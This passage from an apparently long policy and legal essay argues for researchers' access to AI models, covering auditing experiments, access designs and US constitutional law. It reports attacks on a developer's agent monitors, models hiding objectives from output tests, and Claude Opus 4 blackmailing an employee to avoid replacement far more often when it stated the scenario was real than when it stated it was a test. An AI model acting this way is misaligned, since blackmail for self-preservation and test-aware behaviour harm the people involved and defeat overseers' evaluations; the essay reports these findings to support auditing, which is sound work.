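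A test in March 2026 supports Charnock and colleagues' argument. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Prompting the public chatbot could not have revealed them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and developers would have only a narrow right to redact.

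But their main recommendations concern risks from AI that companies use internally. An auditor assigned to those risks may never examine what the public chatbot says to a suicidal teenager. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that a company under investigation shouldn't be able to set different terms for each assessor. Accreditation could reduce that problem, but a small group of organisations would then decide which questions were worth asking.

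*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for good-faith research that follows established good practice, and it doesn't claim that accredited auditors would be enough by themselves. Its case for deep audits is compatible with a right of access for others. Whether such a right would be worth having depends on how much they could learn without seeing inside the model.

### When extra questions can replace deeper access

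Goyal and colleagues ran three simulated audits to find out. For each one, they trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the information available to an auditor and estimates what she wants to know. They varied the probe's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it had, and its size, and ran each combination 64 times.

**Bias.** The first audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, each making a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. With all but the smallest probes, increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap can't exceed 1. Seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs more of them.

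The second audit tested whether the probe could detect manipulated answers in 1,500 other small classifiers. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

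A probe given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Its average score rose by 0.08 when it was given the number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. Extra queries couldn't replace access here because the developer had chosen a plausible false answer.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers from West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. They didn't need to see the software, but they needed a test that the cars wouldn't recognise. An AI developer could likewise give registered auditors a better-behaved model than its customers get. An auditor could look for this by also sending the same prompts from an ordinary account.

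**Lies.** The third audit used four language models whose weights are public, with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell lies from honest replies in transcripts where hidden instructions had told the model either to deceive the user or to answer truthfully. The average scores were:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
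| The layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. Deeper layers added very little on average. With the reply text alone, the score was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so a legal standard based on tests of one model might not suit another.

More access didn't produce a general lie detector either. With all the layers and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. Extra transcripts often lowered their scores on new kinds, probably because the probes fit the first kind too closely.

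These experiments don't show how much access a legislature should require. The first two used tiny classifiers that were little like a commercial chatbot. Their probes were also trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers for which the researchers knew the right answer, and a real auditor has nothing comparable. The third used real language models, but the lies came from a benchmark and none of the models was a leading commercial one. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs, which an auditor couldn't identify in advance. The results do support the second premise for bias, where the reason outputs are enough is simple and should apply to larger models too.

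### Hidden objectives and models that notice a test

Outputs are weaker evidence when the model may be concealing something. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team limited to API access did not. This was a single game with one deliberately prepared model, and because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

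*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a general reason for such failures. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same transcripts as a model without one, so no number of clean transcripts can prove that the objective is absent.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently under test. In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant that could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. These statements may not have caused the difference, and Claude Opus 4 is an old model. But an auditor who saw only the second group of runs would have badly underestimated how often the model resorted to blackmail.

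Seth and Sankarapu accept that output tests are adequate for measuring bias and showing that a model has a given ability. They also concede that methods for reading a model's internal states can't yet settle questions about hidden objectives. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with few false alarms, but Goyal and colleagues got poor results on unfamiliar lies, so such figures may not apply widely.

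A right to outputs would help the public find faults in a model. Developers are right that certifying a model as safe requires more access than that, but this is no reason to exclude people who only want to look for faults.

### Three possible designs

A legislature could choose from at least three designs. Immunity alone would protect researchers from lawsuits and prosecution over good-faith testing, but developers could still refuse to serve them. Vetted access would have a public body approve particular projects and order developers to give those projects access, much as national regulators do for platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. A general right with rate limits would let anyone who proved their identity buy ordinary access up to a fixed volume, and the developer could close their account only for reasons set out in the statute.

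| Concern | Immunity only | Vetted access | General right with rate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure after criticism | Remains | Solved for approved projects | Solved if a neutral body can review closures |
| Range of testers | Anyone, for as long as the developer serves them | People whose projects pass review | Anyone who proves her identity and can pay |
| Dangerous answers | Developer can still close accounts | Reviewers can require secure handling | Needs a list of excluded subjects |
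| Distillation | Developer can still cut off heavy users | Reviewers can check purpose and funding | Volume limits and identity checks reduce the risk |
| Users' privacy | Little affected | Needs strict rules if researchers can see logs | Little affected, because researchers write the prompts |
| Cost | Very low | Public body pays for reviews | Developer pays for checks and appeals, researchers for use |
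| Poor studies | No check beforehand | Reviewers can reject weak plans | No check beforehand, but others can repeat the test |

Immunity is the easiest design to defend because it leaves developers nearly all their control. Developers can therefore still suspend accounts and impose rate limits, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

Vetted access addresses the objections about danger and distillation better than the other designs, and it is the only one of the three suited to logs, reasoning traces or models without safeguards. But it is slow. Developers release new versions so often that if a committee took six months to approve a project, the model to be tested might no longer be in use. Reviewers might also favour established universities over journalists and small charities.

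The general right suits the largest group of studies, which need only what customers can already buy. The limits needn't be high. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the bias estimates used at most 100 queries and the lie detectors at most 3,000 transcripts. Studies that repeat each question many times need more, and Cantor and colleagues collected 6,000 answers from each model. A cap of 50,000 prompts per model would have covered that study and the invented team's, and would still have been far below the volume of the alleged distillation campaigns.

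The designs also work better together. A general right to ordinary outputs would let the vetting body concentrate on dangerous subjects and confidential records. Immunity would still be necessary, because registration identifies a researcher's account to the developer, who could then give it special treatment. She could check for this by running the same prompts through an unregistered account, but only if the law protected her from liability.

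Immunity alone would remove the threat of a lawsuit against the hypothetical team but leave its account closed. Vetted access might reopen the account after a review, perhaps with permission to study real conversations about self-harm. Under the general right, the developer would have to reopen the account unless it could show a reason the statute recognised, and researchers' plans to publish embarrassing transcripts would not count as one.

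## Could the US Constitution block a law that compels access?

The US Constitution probably wouldn't block a law that only required developers to sell researchers the access other customers already get. A law would be harder to defend if it exposed system prompts or reasoning traces, or if it made developers state their views on controversial subjects. No court appears to have ruled on a right to test AI models, so these predictions rest on cases about other industries, including pesticides, farming and social media.

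A developer could object that the law takes its property or forces it to speak. The speech objection is the greater threat to the law, because a court can stop the government from enforcing a law that violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so a developer that wins on property may get money while the law stays in force.

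### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The main case on trade secrets as property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, decided in 1984. Monsanto had to give the government health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. The Court accepted that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. Whether the government took that property by disclosing or using the data depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them:

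| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide statute provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | The government would keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After 1978 | The government could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still chose to submit data in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. Congress could take the same approach to AI by announcing in advance which records researchers may see. Developers replace system prompts often, so within a year or two most of the prompts in use would have been written under the new rule. Training data stays in use longer, and the law firm Jones Walker points out that California's law on training data also covers systems released before the state passed it.

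A developer would rely on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck the law down. According to the lead opinion, permission to sell a lawful product in one state was too small a benefit to justify destroying the value of secret recipes. Not all the judges in the majority joined that opinion, which makes it a weaker precedent.

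In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reached a different result for medicines. Oregon makes drug companies report the reasons for large price rises to a state agency, which can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in these reports, according to the industry's trade association, and the agency had published none of them. The association asked the court to declare that every such publication would be a taking.

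The court applied the *Penn Central* (1978) test, which weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic cost to the owner and the character of the government's action. It held that drug companies knew Oregon's terms and could sell elsewhere if they valued their secrets more. The association cited *Horne* (2015), in which the Supreme Court had refused to treat permission to sell raisins as payment for 47% of a grower's crop. The Ninth Circuit thought medicines were more like pesticides than raisins, because governments have long regulated both medicines and pesticides. Under the ruling, a company can still sue if Oregon publishes a particular secret.

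AI developers could answer that their industry has no long history of regulation. They could also quote Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion in *Monsanto*. In the text on the O'Connor Institute's website, she calls the majority's reliance on past regulation puzzling, since pesticide companies were no less regulated after 1972 than before.

The Supreme Court may soon return to this question, because the drug association has asked it to review the Oregon case. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) lists among the issues whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever expect their trade secrets to stay secret. On 22 June 2026 the Court invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, takes this as a sign that the justices are interested, though he writes for a group that opposes Oregon's law. He also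 reports that xAI warned in a brief that, if the law stands, governments could demand any information consumers might find interesting.

### Ordinary answers and hidden instructions

These precedents would do little for a developer that objected only to researchers prompting its public chatbot. The chatbot's ordinary answers are unlikely to be trade secrets, and a law requiring the developer to sell 20,000 more of them to a university wouldn't make them trade secrets.

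A developer also has to show the court that it has a trade secret. In December 2025 xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that training data could hypothetically be a trade secret, but Chambers quotes him as criticising xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading". According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, xAI hadn't shown that its datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'. Jones Walker reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides were due to file their main briefs by mid-July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

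A developer could make a much more specific claim about a detailed system prompt, or about a large set of full reasoning traces that rivals could use for training. A law that forced the company to publish them would destroy whatever value their secrecy had, just as the tobacco companies would have lost the value of their recipes. The company would keep most of that value if the law instead let a few approved researchers read them under a duty of confidentiality. Courts consider this difference under the *Penn Central* test, so a legislature can considerably reduce the constitutional risk by requiring confidential access instead of publication.

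### Is a prompt like a visitor on private land?

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gives developers an argument that doesn't depend on secrecy. A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to speak to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, regardless of how little it cost the growers, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter private land. A right of access to AI models would also let private individuals use a company's property against its wishes.

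But the growers' land in *Cedar Point* was closed to the public. That was part of the reason the Court distinguished it from the shopping centre in *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), which was open to the public and whose owner had to let students collect petition signatures. A chatbot that anyone with a payment card can use is more like the shopping centre. *Cedar Point* also concerned physical entry, and no court appears to have applied it to prompts sent to an AI model. Even if one did, the researcher would be paying the usual price, so the government might owe the developer very little compensation.

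A law that required a developer to let evaluators into its offices would be much more like the rule that let organisers onto the farm. However, the Court said governments may generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence or permit. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could fit this exception, but a doctoral student with her own research question probably couldn't.

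### What the government can make a company disclose

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels someone to convey a particular message. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. Laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, generally face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and fit it reasonably well.

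Governments have more freedom when they require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

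The Court refused to apply this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including some that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that its subject was controversial. It said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

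In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied these precedents to social media. California's AB 587 required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other kinds of content, and what they did about it. The state called this transparency about a product. The court thought the reports were not commercial speech, because they would reveal each company's opinions on contentious political questions, so it applied strict scrutiny and found this part of the law probably unconstitutional.

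The court suggested that California might instead require platforms to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals, but it didn't decide whether that would be lawful. An output audit resembles this alternative because it shows how a product behaved without asking the company for its opinion.

In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit treated reports about prices as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point because he thought a company's explanation of its pricing strategy was not commercial speech. Judge Bernal also saw a public interest in AB 2013, since the summaries could help people decide whether to trust a model. California therefore has a reasonable chance of defending a law that makes developers publish how many researchers' accounts they closed, but a much poorer chance of defending one that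 makes them define misinformation.

### Does admitting a researcher force the developer to speak?

A developer doesn't make a statement by accepting a customer. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that cut federal funds to universities if they denied military recruiters the access they gave other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute because it regulated what the schools did rather than what they said, and left them free to criticise the military. A developer that had to admit a researcher could likewise publish a reply to her audit.

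Developers could respond that a chatbot, unlike an interview room, produces words. They would cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because each site would be her own expression. If a chatbot's answers are the developer's own expression, a duty to answer a researcher's prompts might also compel speech.

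Even then, the designer won because she objected to a message, and she said she would serve gay customers who wanted other designs. A right of access could protect the researcher's account and leave the developer in control of what the model refuses to write. A law that required a version of the model without safeguards would take away some of that control, so it would be harder to defend if outputs count as the developer's speech.

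### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the Supreme Court decision closest to this question. Texas and Florida had restricted how large platforms could remove posts or make them less visible. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it trains a model to discourage self-harm.

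The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Her doubt applies even more to a chatbot's answer, which usually nobody at the company has read before the customer sees it.

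*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, blaming his conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

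The ruling was provisional. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the outputs as speech "at this stage", and the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that she had broken with a tradition of protecting expression in new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the decision. The rulings on AB 2013 and Oregon's law don't settle whether outputs are speech, because they concern statements a company must write about its products, not a model's answers.

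Conway did let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. That argument helps a company resist a law restricting a chatbot's answers. It is much less useful against a law giving researchers access, because researchers also want to receive answers, and their access would take nothing from other users.

### Claiming the speech without the authorship

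Under US copyright law, a developer almost certainly isn't the author of its model's answers, and its terms assign the customer any rights it might have. OpenAI's terms have warned that outputs may not represent its views. A developer with such terms would find it awkward to tell a court that the same answers are its protected speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment, like copyright, shouldn't cover text without a human source. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, questions what First Amendment role the defendants had if they weren't claiming to be the publishers.

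The two positions are compatible in law, because people can speak in words they didn't write. A newspaper that prints a Shakespeare sonnet has no copyright in the poem, but the government still can't forbid the newspaper to print it. A developer could similarly disclaim authorship and say that it communicates answers selected by its own standards.

The newspaper's editor chose the sonnet, so a developer would need to point to a similar choice by its staff, such as a rule about how the model should respond to suicidal users. This could justify protecting the rule, and perhaps answers that clearly carry it out, but it is a weak reason to treat every sentence as the company's message. A developer that claims an answer as its own message will also find it harder to deny responsibility when someone sues over harm the answer caused.

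### The researcher's right to publish

Researchers have First Amendment rights of their own. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call about a pay dispute, because the subject was of public concern and he had played no part in the recording. A state would therefore need a very strong justification to punish an auditor for publishing accurate, lawfully obtained results about a chatbot's safety.

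The First Amendment binds the government but not private companies, so a developer that closes an account over a critical report doesn't violate it. A researcher can also sign away some of her freedom to speak. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. A court would probably also let a developer seek damages from an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

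A right to publish findings also doesn't include a right to collect them. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a broadcaster wanted to inspect a county jail where a prisoner had killed himself, and the Court held that the press had no greater right to enter than the public. If the government can keep reporters out of a public jail, the First Amendment won't give researchers access to a private company's model, so they need a statute to compel it.

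### The three designs by legal risk

A law that only gives researchers immunity carries the least constitutional risk, because it takes nothing from the developer and does not require it to say anything. The main risk would come from a clause that also let researchers publish trade secrets, because a developer could argue that the government had destroyed its property by removing its right to sue. A legislature can avoid this by limiting the immunity to testing and publishing ordinary outputs.

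A general right with rate limits is somewhat riskier because it makes developers serve people they would rather exclude. *PruneYard* and *FAIR* should protect it if researchers pay the normal price, get the normal product and can't override the model's refusals. The statute would compel speech if it also made developers give reasons for closing an account. Platforms faced a similar duty in *Moody*, to explain each removed post, and the Court told the lower courts to ask whether it unduly burdened the platforms' expression. A short factual notice naming the rule a researcher broke would have a good chance of passing that test.

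Vetted access is the riskiest design if it covers system prompts, reasoning traces or models without safeguards. Congress could reduce the risk by announcing the rules in advance, requiring confidentiality and compensating developers who prove a loss. The confidentiality terms would probably survive a challenge from researchers. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing what it had learned only through pretrial discovery, though it could print the same facts if it got them elsewhere. Vetted access is not much riskier than the general right if the projects use only ordinary outputs, as the hypothetical team's study of self-harm does.
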